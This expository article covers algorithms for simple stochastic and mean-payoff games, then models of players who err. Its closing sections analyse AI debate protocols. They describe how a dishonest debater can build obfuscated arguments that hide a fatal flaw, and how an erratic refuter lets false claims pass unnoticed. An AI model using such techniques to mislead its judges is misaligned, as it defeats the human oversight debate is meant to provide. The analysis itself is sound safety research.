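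With k chance vertices there are k! orders, and each takes polynomial time to test. Five chance vertices give 120 orders, but 20 give more than 10^18. Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen and Peter Bro Miltersen later combined value iteration with backward search and reduced the factor k! to roughly 2^k, which makes 20 chance vertices feasible. Either method can handle a very large game with few chance vertices, but a game in which one participant moves at random on every turn has too many for both.

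### Deleting arrows at random

In 1995 Walter Ludwig found the first algorithm for these games that beats exponential time in the worst case. It improves one vertex at a time and chooses at random where to look. Zwick analyses a more general version, which also allows more than two arrows per vertex:

1. Start with any strategy for the maximizer. Pick a random arrow that the strategy doesn't use, and delete it.
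2. Solve the smaller game in the same way, starting from the current strategy.
3. Put the arrow back. If switching to it is no improvement, the strategy is optimal for the whole game.
4. Otherwise, make the switch and start again on the whole game from the new strategy.

Step 4 returns to a game of the original size, but the new strategy usually settles many of the choices. The unused arrows can be ranked, from lowest to highest, by the best result the maximizer could get without each one. If the random pick is the i-th arrow, the strategy after step 4 beats everything the maximizer could do without that arrow, and therefore everything the maximizer could do without any one of the i − 1 arrows ranked below it. Since strategies only get better from here, every later one must use all i arrows, so the choices at i vertices are fixed. The program doesn't identify these vertices, but it makes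 no more switches at them.

If every vertex has two arrows, this reasoning bounds the expected number of strategies the algorithm visits by a function F with F(0) = 1 and

F(n) = F(n − 1) + (F(n − 1) + F(n − 2) + … + F(0))/n,

where n is the number of vertices at which the maximizer moves. The first term is for the smaller game in step 2, where one vertex has lost its choice. The second is the average cost of starting again with between 1 and n vertices settled.

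The first values of F(n) are 1, 2, 3½ and 5⅔, and Bernd Gärtner showed in 2002 that F(n) is always below e^(2√n). For 100 vertices, F is about 28 million, compared with 10^30 possible strategies. For 1,000 vertices, it is about 10^26, so even this bound doesn't guarantee that large games can be solved in practice.

Zwick's improvement matters when vertices have more than two arrows. With m arrows in total, the older analysis gave an exponent of order √(n ln(m/√n)), and Zwick reduced it to √(n ln(m/n)). If each vertex has three arrows, for example, the bound falls from e^(O(√(n ln n))) to e^(O(√n)), where O hides a constant factor. As of July 2026, this was the fastest known algorithm for these games in general, and no known deterministic algorithm was faster than exponential.

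### From games to contractions

The next two advances came from a more general problem. One round of value iteration is a map f that turns a list of d numbers, one for each vertex, into another such list. In the maximum norm, the distance between two lists is the largest difference in any position. As in the previous section, if each move ends the game with probability γ, then f multiplies distances by at most 1 − γ. It is therefore a contraction, and its only fixed point is the list of the game's values.

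Value iteration applies f repeatedly. A cleverer algorithm could apply f to lists it chooses and use each result to rule out part of the space. Chen and colleagues had already shown that a number of evaluations proportional to d × log(1/ε) is enough to find a list that f changes by at most ε, but their algorithm took exponential time to work out which list to try next.

Chen and colleagues also found a way to split the problem into two blocks of positions. An outer solver proposes numbers for one block, and for each proposal an inner solver finds numbers for the other. If the inner answers were inconsistent with one another, the outer solver would seem to be working on a map that is not a contraction. To prevent this, they require any two inner answers to be no further apart than the proposals that led to them.

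Andrei Feodorov and Sebastian Haslebacher saw that splitting into many small blocks saves much more time. With about √d blocks of about √d positions each, the slow calculation deals with only one block at a time, so the total time is exponential in roughly √d instead of d. This gave the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games, with a running time similar to that of Ludwig's randomized one.

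### A shrinking cube

In October 2026 Soleymani and Farina reduced the time to

log(1/ε)^(O(log² d)),

which is quasipolynomial. The bound applies to every map that never increases maximum-norm distances. For a contraction, the algorithm gets within ε of the fixed point itself, with log(1/(γε)) in place of log(1/ε).

The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point, starting with every coordinate between 0 and 1. In each round, it moves one of the two faces in every coordinate inwards by an eighth of the side length. The fixed point can't be close to both faces, so at least one is always safe to move. Each round leaves 7/8 of the side length, so about 5.2 rounds give one more binary digit of every value, and 300 binary digits take about 1,560 rounds.

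The algorithm labels each coordinate to decide which face to move. The label must be "lo" if the fixed point lies in the lowest eighth of the range and "hi" if it lies in the highest eighth. Otherwise, either label is allowed. The algorithm moves the upper face inward after "lo" and the lower face inward after "hi".

Evaluating f once at the centre of the cube gives some information about the labels. Suppose there are two coordinates and the fixed point is (0.05, 0.9). The centre is (0.5, 0.5), which is off by 0.45 in the first coordinate and 0.4 in the second, so its distance from the fixed point is 0.45. Since f is a contraction, f(0.5, 0.5) is less than 0.45 away from the fixed point in each coordinate. Its first coordinate must therefore be below 0.5, and we can correctly label that coordinate "lo". But its second coordinate only has to be above 0.45. If it were 0.46, we would label the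 second coordinate "lo" as well, move the upper face to 0.875 and cut off the fixed point.

So one evaluation gives a reliable label only for the coordinate where the fixed point is furthest from the centre, and for any others where its distance falls short of that maximum by at most a margin proportional to γ, which may be exponentially small. Soleymani and Farina call this a thin labelling.

### Recursion on half the coordinates

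To get better labels, the algorithm uses many thin labellings of boxes with slightly shifted faces. These boxes no longer have equal sides, so evaluating f at the centre isn't enough, and the algorithm must find a better test point.

The algorithm first sorts the coordinates by side length and finds the median. It solves for the coordinates narrower than the median while holding all the others at the centre of the box, and then does the same for the wider ones. Each group contains at most half the coordinates, so the algorithm can call itself to solve each as a smaller fixed-point problem. For a stochastic game, holding a coordinate fixed means replacing a vertex with an end point that has a set payoff.

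Let t be half the median side. The algorithm combines the two solutions into a test point x, adjusted so that each narrow coordinate is at most t from both of its faces and each wide one is at least t from both. It then evaluates f(x). If f(x) is almost equal to x, x is the answer. Otherwise, the algorithm labels each face "hi" if f(x) is at least t away from it and "lo" if f(x) is closer.

Let e be the distance from x to the fixed point. Soleymani and Farina prove that some face is at most t − e from the fixed point and some face is at least t + e from it. Applying f reduces the error to at most (1 − γ)e, so the estimated distance to the nearest face is at most t − γe. This is below t, so the face's label is correct. Similarly, the furthest face gets the label "hi".

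### A majority vote of unreliable labels

Each of the 2d faces is at an unknown distance from the fixed point. A thin labelling is guaranteed to be correct only for the nearest and furthest faces. The algorithm can change which faces these are by shifting a face by a known amount, then query again.

The simplest plan would be to move the "lo" faces outwards, ask again, move the "hi" faces inwards, ask once more and take a majority vote. This doubles the margin within which the labels are reliable, but each step can be no larger than the original margin. The number of questions grows with the ratio of the margin we want to the one we have, so it is exponential when γ is exponentially small.

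Soleymani and Farina use boosting instead, a technique from machine learning that combines many weak predictors into a reliable one. In its standard form, AdaBoost, every item starts with weight 1. After each round of labelling, we multiply the weight of a wrongly labelled item by √3 and divide that of a correctly labelled one by √3. If the wrong labels never carry more than a quarter of the total weight, the total falls by a factor of at least

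¾ × 1/√3 + ¼ × √3 = √3/2, or about 0.87.

With 200 faces, the total is below 1 after 37 rounds. An item with at least as many wrong labels as right ones would alone weigh at least 1, so by then most labels must be right for every item.

AdaBoost needs the correct labels to update the weights, and they are unknown here. The algorithm instead caps the total weight of the faces near each extreme. It then ensures that one of two things happens. Take the faces furthest from the fixed point, and let τ be the desired margin.

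The algorithm tries 64 times to push the furthest faces inwards, by τ/32 each time. It finds the labels for each push by calling itself with a much smaller margin and three quarters of the current weight limit. Those labels are reliable as long as the faces at the very top carry no more weight than that reduced limit. If this holds all 64 times, the greatest distance falls by 2τ. Every face that started within τ of the maximum has then moved in by more than τ, so the algorithm can label them all "hi".

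If it doesn't hold, at some point more than three quarters of the weight limit lay in a narrow band at the top. One call with half the margin labels that whole band correctly. The wrong labels then carry less than a quarter of the limit, as boosting requires, so this call counts as one round of voting.

Each nested call either requires a smaller margin or has a lower weight limit. The limits at the two extremes start at 2d each, and their product can fall by a quarter only O(log d) times before the vote is decided. The number of thin labellings is therefore log(1/(γε)) to a power of order log d. The recursion on half the coordinates adds about log d levels, and each level multiplies the amount of work, which gives log² d in the exponent.

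### Exact values and strategies

For a simple stochastic game, both γ and ε must be exponentially small, but the running time depends only on their logarithms, which are polynomial in the size n of the game. The total running time is 2 to a power of order log³ n.

A sufficiently accurate approximation also determines the exact values. With k fair coins, their denominators are at most 2^k, so two different candidate values are at least 4^−k apart. An approximation with an error below a third of that gap leaves only one candidate.

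Once the values of a stopping game are known, each player can play optimally by moving to the successor with the best value. In mean-payoff games, the values alone are not enough. In one small example, the maximizer can move from u to w, where the payment is 0 on every move forever, or pay 1 to go to x, which leads straight back to u. All three vertices have value 0, because paying 1 once doesn't change the long-run average, but a maximizer who always goes to x pays ½ per move on average. The right move is obvious here, but Dorfman and Zwick (2026) prove in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that a fast method for finding optimal strategies from the values would also give a fast way to solve mean-payoff games from scratch.

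Soleymani and Farina's bound describes growth and is of little use for games of ordinary size. For a game with 100 vertices, their analysis allows more than 10^80 rounds of voting for a single labelling, while each player has at most 2^100, or about 10^30, strategies. The actual number of rounds may be far lower, but strategy improvement or Ludwig's method is the sensible choice for a game of that size.

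### OpenAI's algorithms

OpenAI released its own quasipolynomial algorithms at the same time. Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More* on October 7 that they were part of a collection of 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a web catalogue of the release, groups the algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games as one family of results.

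Soleymani and Farina explain that OpenAI's algorithms rely on the structure of the games, particularly monotonicity. Monotonicity means that raising some of the numbers in a list never lowers any of the results of one round of value iteration. Their own algorithm doesn't need this property, or even a description of the game. It only needs to evaluate f, so it also works for contractions that have nothing to do with games.

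### Polynomial time

Monotonicity alone can't bring the running time down from quasipolynomial to polynomial. Soleymani and Farina cite a 2026 lower bound for algorithms that search for a fixed point of a monotone map on a grid using only evaluations of the map. On a d-dimensional grid with N points per side, such an algorithm needs at least (log N) to a power of order log d evaluations, even if it is randomized and there is only one fixed point. For contractions, a polynomial number of evaluations is enough, and the difficulty is the time it takes to choose them. A polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games therefore has to use either the contraction property or the game's equations.

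In November 2025 a preprint announced a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, an important special case, but specialists did not adopt the claim. In July 2026 Zwick still gave n^(O(log n)) as the best bound and called finding a polynomial-time algorithm a major open problem, and Soleymani and Farina also credited earlier work only with quasipolynomial algorithms.

In a post dated November 28, 2026, Kalai lists a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information. Condon's games belong to this class, so the result puts them in P and answers a question open since 1992. Through the reductions in the previous section, it also gives polynomial-time algorithms for parity games, mean-payoff games and their stochastic versions.

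Kalai's entry is a single line and names no author or paper. Two other papers from November, one by Chen and colleagues and the other *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* by Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), still describe the question as open and don't mention the new algorithm. Kalai is well placed to judge such a result, since he invented one of the two randomized simplex methods behind the subexponential algorithms for games. But one line is weak evidence for details such as the degree of the polynomial, which will decide whether the algorithm is useful in practice.

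Linear programming already solved games with one player and coins in polynomial time, but the number of arithmetic steps could grow with the number of digits in the probabilities. That month, OpenAI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, as Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The number of steps now depends only on the number of unknowns and constraints, so solving a game against nature on an explicit graph takes no more steps when its probabilities have 1,000 digits than when they have two.

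None of this extends easily to games where players move simultaneously. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm can approximate the values of Shapley's discounted games. We can approximate an undiscounted game that may go on forever by a discounted one, but the discount factor may have to be doubly exponentially close to 1. Then even log(1/γ) is exponential, and so is the running time. Near-optimal strategies in these undiscounted games can also require probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponential space. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that approximate values nevertheless have short certificates that a program can check in polynomial time.

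## Modelling a participant who errs

The algorithms in the previous section require a probability for every random move, and calling a participant erratic doesn't supply one. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that a player should treat an opponent's choice like a move by chance and assign a probability to each reply. In one of his examples, you can take a guaranteed sum or rely on a stranger, who chooses between a dollar and nothing for themselves. You get a million dollars if the stranger takes the dollar, and nothing otherwise. People told Rosenthal they would settle for a guaranteed sum below a million, even when he assured them that the stranger was very sensible.

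There are several ways to choose the probabilities. They lead to different values, and sometimes to different best moves.

### Uniformly random moves

In the simplest model, every legal move is equally likely on every turn. In the four-vertex game, which has value ¾ under good play, the minimizer moves only at b. If a fair coin moves there instead, then

b = (a + s)/2 = a/2 + ¼ and a = ½ + b/2 = ⅝ + a/4,

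so a = 5/6. Only one strategist is left, so on an explicit graph a linear program finds the value. A formula-described game becomes a game against nature and stays PSPACE-complete.

This model has no parameter to estimate, but it depends heavily on what counts as a move. If a refuter has ten replies and only one is good, a random refuter picks it one time in ten. If we list nine wordings of the good reply as separate moves, the chance rises to one in two, although the debate is the same.

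### Trembles

A tremble is a random move made with small probability ε by a player who otherwise plays well. Selten (1974) introduced the idea in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* to deal with strategies that prescribe foolish moves at positions the players never expect to reach. If everyone trembles occasionally, play can reach any position, so a good strategy has to be sensible everywhere. Selten studied the limit as ε goes to zero, but to model an erratic participant we keep ε fixed.

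Suppose the minimizer at b means to go to s, but with probability ε picks one of the two arrows at random. Then

b = (1 − ε) × ½ + ε × (a + ½)/2,

and substituting this into a = ½ + b/2 gives

a = (¾ − ε/8)/(1 − ε/4).

This is ¾ when ε = 0, about 0.756 when ε = 0.1 and 5/6 when ε = 1.

Strategies that are equally good against a perfect opponent can also differ against one who trembles. A maximizer who goes to r the first time and to s if the token ever comes back wins with probability exactly ¾, whatever the minimizer does. A maximizer who always goes to r wins with probability at least ¾, and wins more often if the minimizer trembles.

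On a graph, we can model a tremble by adding a chance vertex before each of the erratic player's vertices. The new game still has two strategic players and chance moves, so unlike uniformly random play, trembling doesn't make the game easier to solve.

There is a general limit on how far trembles can move the value. Suppose the erratic player has at most T turns, and imagine drawing in advance the turns on which a tremble will happen. With probability (1 − ε)^T there are none, and the game goes exactly as the players intended. In the remaining cases anything may happen, but a chance of winning can't change by more than 1. So for any pair of intended strategies, trembles change the maximizer's chance of winning by at most

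1 − (1 − ε)^T.

If the payoff for every pair of strategies changes by at most this much, so does the value of the game. For ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.18 over 20 turns and about 0.63 over 100 turns. To keep it below 0.05 over 20 turns, the player can tremble on at most about one turn in 390.

The bound allows for a single tremble losing a won game. A tremble at b does much less damage. The token reaches b half the time, a tremble there picks the wrong arrow half the time, and the wrong arrow raises the value at b by ¼. Trembles at b therefore raise the value of the game by ε/16, or about 0.006 for ε = 0.1, which is nearly the whole shift from 0.75 to 0.756. The prime-counting debate comes closer to the bound, because Bob can no longer expose Alice's false total once he picks a half with a correct count. If he trembles on 1% of his turns and half of those trembles pick the wrong half,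 then over 20 rounds he fails to expose a false total with probability 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5%.

### Setting a trap

Suppose someone defending a claim can choose between two arguments. The first is sound and wins with probability 0.8 against any refuter (the judge is sometimes hard to convince). The second is a trap that only one of the refuter's ten possible replies refutes, so it wins with probability 0.9 against a refuter who picks a reply at random, but never against a perfect one.

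Against a refuter who trembles with probability ε, the trap wins with probability 0.9ε. The sound argument wins with probability 0.8, so the trap is better only if ε exceeds 8/9. The threshold is high because setting the trap for a competent refuter lowers the probability of winning by 0.8, while using the sound argument against a random one lowers it by only 0.1.

Longer traps can work against a refuter who errs far less often. Suppose the refuter has to find the one good reply among ten on each of 18 turns, and a single miss lets the argument through. A refuter with ε = 0.1 plays well 90% of the time and otherwise picks a reply at random, so it gets each reply right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. The trap then wins with probability 1 − 0.91^18, or about 0.82, which makes it the better choice against this refuter.

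### Errors that are likelier when they cost less

People usually make small mistakes more often than large ones, whereas a trembling player is as likely to make a move that loses the game as one that is slightly inferior. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes psychological experiments in which subjects compared the intensity of two lights or two sounds, and their answers were most erratic when the difference was small. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) applied the same idea to games. Its players choose better moves more often than worse ones, and expect the others to do the same.

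In the usual version, a player picks the first of two moves with probability

1/(1 + e^(−λx)),

where x is how much more the first move is worth and λ measures the player's precision. If λ is 0, both moves are equally likely, and as λ grows the player approaches perfect play. With λ = 4, a move that is better by 0.1 gets chosen 60% of the time, and one that is better by 1 gets chosen 98% of the time. If there are more than two moves, each has a weight of e^(λ × its worth).

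The precision λ depends on the units of payoff, so its value means little without them. For payoffs between 0 and 1, such as chances of winning, *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites behavioural estimates of λ between 4 and 16. A minimizer with λ = 4 makes the wrong move at b about 24% of the time, which raises the value of the four-vertex game to 0.785. With λ = 16, the minimizer errs there less than 2% of the time, and the value is 0.752.

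The trap does badly against such a refuter because the refuter loses the whole game by missing the refutation. The trap wins 14% of the time when λ = 4 and about once in a million games when λ = 16. It does better than the sound argument only when λ is below 0.81.

But these errors can compound. Rosenthal gives an example in which two players take turns to stop or continue, and each picks the better option with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is the difference in payoff. At the last position, the player stops with probability 0.9. One move earlier, the other player gets 8 from stopping and expects 7.3 from continuing, because the opponent may fail to stop. That player therefore stops with probability only 0.78. Continuing is more likely at earlier positions and certain at the earliest ones, although perfect players would stop at the first move.

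Experiments on games of this kind, called centipede games, partly support this. Goeree and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of players stop at the first opportunity. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, extended their model to games played in turns and showed that it could explain behaviour in their 1992 centipede experiment without assuming altruism, as the earlier explanation had. Centipede games are not zero-sum, though, and both players gain when the game goes on, so the results don't carry over directly to debates.

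Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok objected in 2008 that the model, in its most general form, can fit any behaviour in any such game. Goeree and colleagues accept this for the general form, in which one move may have systematically larger random errors than another. They reply that researchers nearly always assume independent errors with the same distribution for every move, which rules out, for example, choosing the worse of two moves more often than the better one. An accurate prediction about a debate still requires an accurate estimate of λ, which should come from other debates.

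*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) gives some evidence on how language models err. It tested four open-weight models on all 144 two-player games in which each player has two moves and ranks the four outcomes without ties. For each game, it compared the average payoffs of the move game theory recommends and the other move against an opponent who picks either move with equal probability. Three of the models chose the recommended move more often the larger its advantage in average payoff, chose at chance when the averages were equal, and tended to reject the recommended move when its average was lower. This looks like quantal response, not trembling at a fixed rate. The three models chose as if the opponent were random, which is the assumption that makes traps attractive. The fourth, a reasoning model, usually played the recommended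 move even in complicated games.

These were single moves in games where every payoff was shown. In a debate, a participant first has to work out what each reply is worth, so the same model could be much less precise.

### A hidden mode

A participant may also be skilled on some occasions and hopeless on others, without anyone else knowing which. Suppose the refuter plays perfectly in one mode and at random in the other, and is in the random mode with probability h. For a single turn, this is the same as trembling with probability h, so the trap is the better choice only if h is above 8/9. Over several turns the two models differ, because errors now cluster and the defender can learn from them which mode the refuter is in.

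Suppose h = ½ and the defender can first ask a free test question with one good answer in ten. A wrong answer proves that the refuter is in the random mode. After a right answer, the chance of the random mode falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1 in 11. So the defender should set the trap after a wrong answer, which happens 45% of the time, and use the sound argument otherwise. This wins with probability

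0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.845,

compared with 0.8 without the test.

If the refuter's mode can change during the debate, earlier evidence about it becomes less reliable. *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung, 2001) studies processes in which the mode changes at random. If the refuter switches modes with probability 0.2 between the test and the argument, the trap wins only 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the time even after a wrong answer, and the defender should stick to the sound argument.

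Both examples are partially observed Markov decision processes, in which one player moves against chance but sees only clues about the current state. The player keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After each move, the player works out how likely each state has become, discards the states that don't fit the latest observation and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

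Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best strategy is PSPACE-complete when the states are hidden and the number of moves is finite. The same problem with visible states takes polynomial time. The input lists every state, but the best move depends on the player's belief about the current state, and the number of possible beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of moves. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that no algorithm can solve every case exactly if play can go on forever, a result cited in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026).

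Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that the problem stays PSPACE-hard even if the player learns the exact state with probability ½ on each turn and otherwise gets an ordinary clue. The player might never learn the state, so it has to plan for that case too to be sure of the best possible result. Without any clues in between, the problem is NP-complete, because the player only has to remember the last state revealed and the moves since.

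All this assumes that h is known. If it isn't, a cautious defender might prefer a strategy that does well whichever mode the refuter is in, and randomizing can help. If one opening wins only in the first mode and another only in the second, neither guarantees any chance of winning, but choosing between them by a coin flip wins half the time in either mode. Brice and colleagues prove that with n possible modes, randomizing among n fixed strategies is enough, and that the problem with finitely many moves remains PSPACE-complete.

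When there are only two modes and the participant never switches between them, the difficulty depends on the target probability of winning. In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, Raskin and Sankur (2014) show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a strategy can reach a given probability in both modes, even in games without cycles. But a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the probability can be brought as close to 1 as we like in both modes. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) extend the polynomial-time result to any fixed number of modes.

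They use a deck of cards to illustrate how a player learns the mode. If one card is missing, a player who keeps drawing a card and shuffling it back in will eventually see the other 51 and know which is missing. If one card is duplicated, it will probably turn up most often, but the player can never be certain which card it is. A refuter who never errs in the skilled mode is like the first deck, because a single error shows that the refuter is not in that mode. If the skilled refuter only errs less often, the defender can only guess the mode from the number of errors.

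A skilled refuter might also fail the test question on purpose to lure the defender into the trap. The refuter's moves then no longer follow fixed probabilities, and the debate is again a game between two strategic players, one of whom has private information.

### One flaw among a million claims

Suppose a false claim rests on ten sub-claims, each of these rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. Each false claim above the bottom level has exactly one false sub-claim, so only one path leads to the single false statement among the million at the bottom. The refuter picks one sub-claim at each level, and the judge can check the statement the refuter reaches at the bottom.

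A perfect refuter finds the flaw every time, while a random refuter, with one chance in ten of choosing correctly at each of six levels, finds it on average once in a million debates. The chance that a random refuter finds it at least once in N debates is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^N, so an even chance takes about 693,000 debates. Checking the bottom statements in random order, without any debate, gives an even chance after 500,000 checks. A random refuter is therefore no better than checking statements directly.

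| Refuter | Finds the flaw in one debate |
|---|---|
| Random on every turn | 0.0001% |
| Trembles, ε = 0.5 | 2.8% |
| Trembles, ε = 0.1 | 57% |
| Quantal response, λ = 4 | 0.3% |
| Quantal response, λ = 8 | 98% |
| Skilled or random for the whole debate, equally likely | 50% |

The refuter with ε = 0.5 and the one with a hidden mode make equally many random moves on average. But the first can err separately at each of the six moves it must get right, while the second either gets all six right or almost certainly fails. The first has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 25 debates. Repetition helps the second only if its mode is drawn afresh for each debate. If it is permanently in the random mode, an even chance again takes 693,000 debates.

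The figure for λ = 4 is low because of Rosenthal's compounding. On the last level, this refuter picks the false statement with probability 0.86. If that held on every level, the refuter would find the flaw in 40% of debates. But a refuter who may go wrong later has less to gain from choosing well now, so on the first level this one picks the right sub-claim only 11% of the time, hardly better than chance. With λ = 8, the later moves are reliable enough to make choosing well on the first level seem worthwhile. Both values lie within the range estimated for people, so a rough estimate of precision is of very little use in predicting how a long debate will go.

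The figures also depend on the flaw being confined to one path. The algebraic encodings used in interactive proofs spread it out, so almost any random challenge exposes it.

### Whose errors mislead the judge

For a true claim, the defender is the side in the right, and for a false claim it is the refuter. There are four cases in which one side errs and the other plays well:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
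|---|---|---|
| The side in the right errs | The defender spoils a good case, and the judge may reject a true claim | The refuter misses the flaw, and the judge may accept a false claim |
| The side in the wrong errs | The refuter attacks badly, and the true claim stands | The defender lies badly, and the false claim falls |

Only the errors in the first row cause wrong verdicts. Those in the second row are harmless because an optimal strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent, including an erratic one. This holds only if the side that is right keeps to that strategy. A defender with a true claim and a sound argument might set the trap because they expect a random refuter. If the refuter is competent, the defender will lose a debate they would have won four times out of five by arguing honestly.

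Suppose that true claims have only the sound argument, false claims have only the trap, and the refuter trembles with probability ε. True claims then win with probability 0.8 whatever ε is, while false claims win with probability 0.9ε, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.9ε. The gap is 0.71 at ε = 0.1 and zero at ε = 8/9. With a random refuter (ε = 1) it is negative, meaning that false claims win more often than true ones.

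Suppose the defender also errs, and with probability δ produces a worthless argument that always loses. The winning probabilities of true and false claims shrink by the same factor, and the gap between them becomes (1 − δ)(0.8 − 0.9ε). An erratic defender can therefore make the debate less informative, but only an erratic refuter can make it misleading. The defender's errors don't change the probability that a winning claim is true. If half of all claims are true, a claim that wins against a refuter with ε = 0.1 is true with probability 0.8/0.89, or about 90%. Against a random refuter, the probability is 0.8/1.7, or 47%, slightly below the 50% before the debate.

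## Judging an AI debate protocol when one debater is erratic

An erratic refuter lets false claims through, and how many depends on the rules of the debate. Each of the three main protocols for AI debate has a theorem that truth wins, but all three theorems assume the refuter plays well.

### What the theorems require of the debaters

The theorem of Irving and colleagues assumes that both sides play optimally. It fails when the refuter plays randomly, as in the prime-counting debate, where Bob almost never exposed Alice's false total. A defender who makes a mistake can also lose, because each debate follows a single line of argument and a debater who abandons it loses. In the vacation example, if Alice responds to Bob's suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", Bob should win, even if Hawaii is the best choice.

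Training itself might produce an erratic refuter. Irving and colleagues worry that agents who have learned to be honest could forget how to deal with dishonesty, so an occasional lie would win.

Optimal play may also need unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that avoid this requirement. In the simplest one, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A step can appeal to human judgement, for example on whether a study of caffeine and learning has a clear methodological flaw. The debater who is right can win against an opponent with unlimited computing power, using little more computing than the steps take.

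But Bob has to know which step is wrong. If one step in a million is wrong and he names a step at random, he finds it in about one debate in a million. Another version uses the halving game from the proof that quantified formulas are PSPACE-complete. If Bob picks each half by coin flip, he needs about 20 flips and has the same odds of finding the wrong step.

If Alice is the erratic one, she can lose even when her claim is true. Suppose she gets each of the million steps wrong with probability one in a million. Her chance of a flawless transcript is about 37%, and a competent Bob defeats her the rest of the time.

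People often disagree, so a third version treats human judgement as random. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, and Bob can stop the debate and have the judge poll people about that step. True claims then win with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5. This guarantee requires that small changes in people's answers have a limited effect on the result. If the result changes by no more than the answers do, the number of people polled doesn't depend on the length of the debate. Even then, the protocol as written needs about 20 million judgements.

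After training, these protocols run without a human judge, and people trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. An erratic Bob who misses a flaw therefore looks the same as a competent Bob who has found nothing wrong.

### When a good refuter can't find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

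They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number and the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, arguing that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The refuter knows that one of these statements is false, but a refuter who could reliably say which one, here and at every later split, could factor the number.

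Saying that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help, because a dishonest refuter can say the same about a sound argument. A step the judge checks is always correct in a sound argument and almost always correct in a dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano also describe how to construct such arguments in ordinary language. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would support the answer and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has a lot of false assumptions to build on.

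A refuter facing such an argument does no better than a coin flip at each split, so it is only as likely to find the flaw as a random search. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either small enough to search or so robust that only a large number of flaws could make it wrong.

In other ways, this refuter is very different from a random one. It finds ordinary flaws easily and knows that the claim is false. Replacing a random refuter with a skilled one helps, but making the skilled one somewhat better may make no difference against an obfuscated argument.

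### Asking the refuter for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses what such a refuter does know. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims, and human judgement settles the last one. Alice earns points when Bob's probabilities are inconsistent or wrong in the direction she named.

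Suppose Alice hides one false sub-claim among ten and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again one level down, the error falls to about 0.01, and she earns very little.

The protocol works for arguments that don't depend too heavily on any one sub-claim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true, any error overturns it, and ρ is 10.

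Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with a debate in which Bob picks sub-claims at random. With q sub-claims at each of d levels, random picking gives a gap between honest and dishonest play of 1/q^d, while their protocol gives a gap of order 1/ρ^d. For ten sub-claims, six levels and a ρ of 4, the gap is one in a million with random picking and about one in 4,000 with their protocol. But if every sub-claim is essential, ρ equals q and the protocol has no advantage over random picking.

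The theorem requires different things of the two debaters:

- An honest Alice must know the answer to every sub-claim and have a stable way of splitting the claim. She then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, including a random one.
- For every dishonest Alice, there is some Bob who keeps her average payoff below roughly that amount multiplied by the probability that her answer is correct.

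The second guarantee does not cover a Bob who gives every claim a probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. Against him, Alice can pass on every round but the last, which carries by far the largest reward. If she knows the answer to the last small question, she earns the difference between it and Bob's number, which is ½ on average, whether or not her original claim was true. Honest play against a competent Bob would earn her only about 1/16,000 when ρ is 4 and there are six levels.

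Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average payoff to judge whether training has succeeded. But when Bob is erratic, a high payoff is no evidence that Alice is right, and a payoff far above the honest level is a sign that Bob is playing badly.

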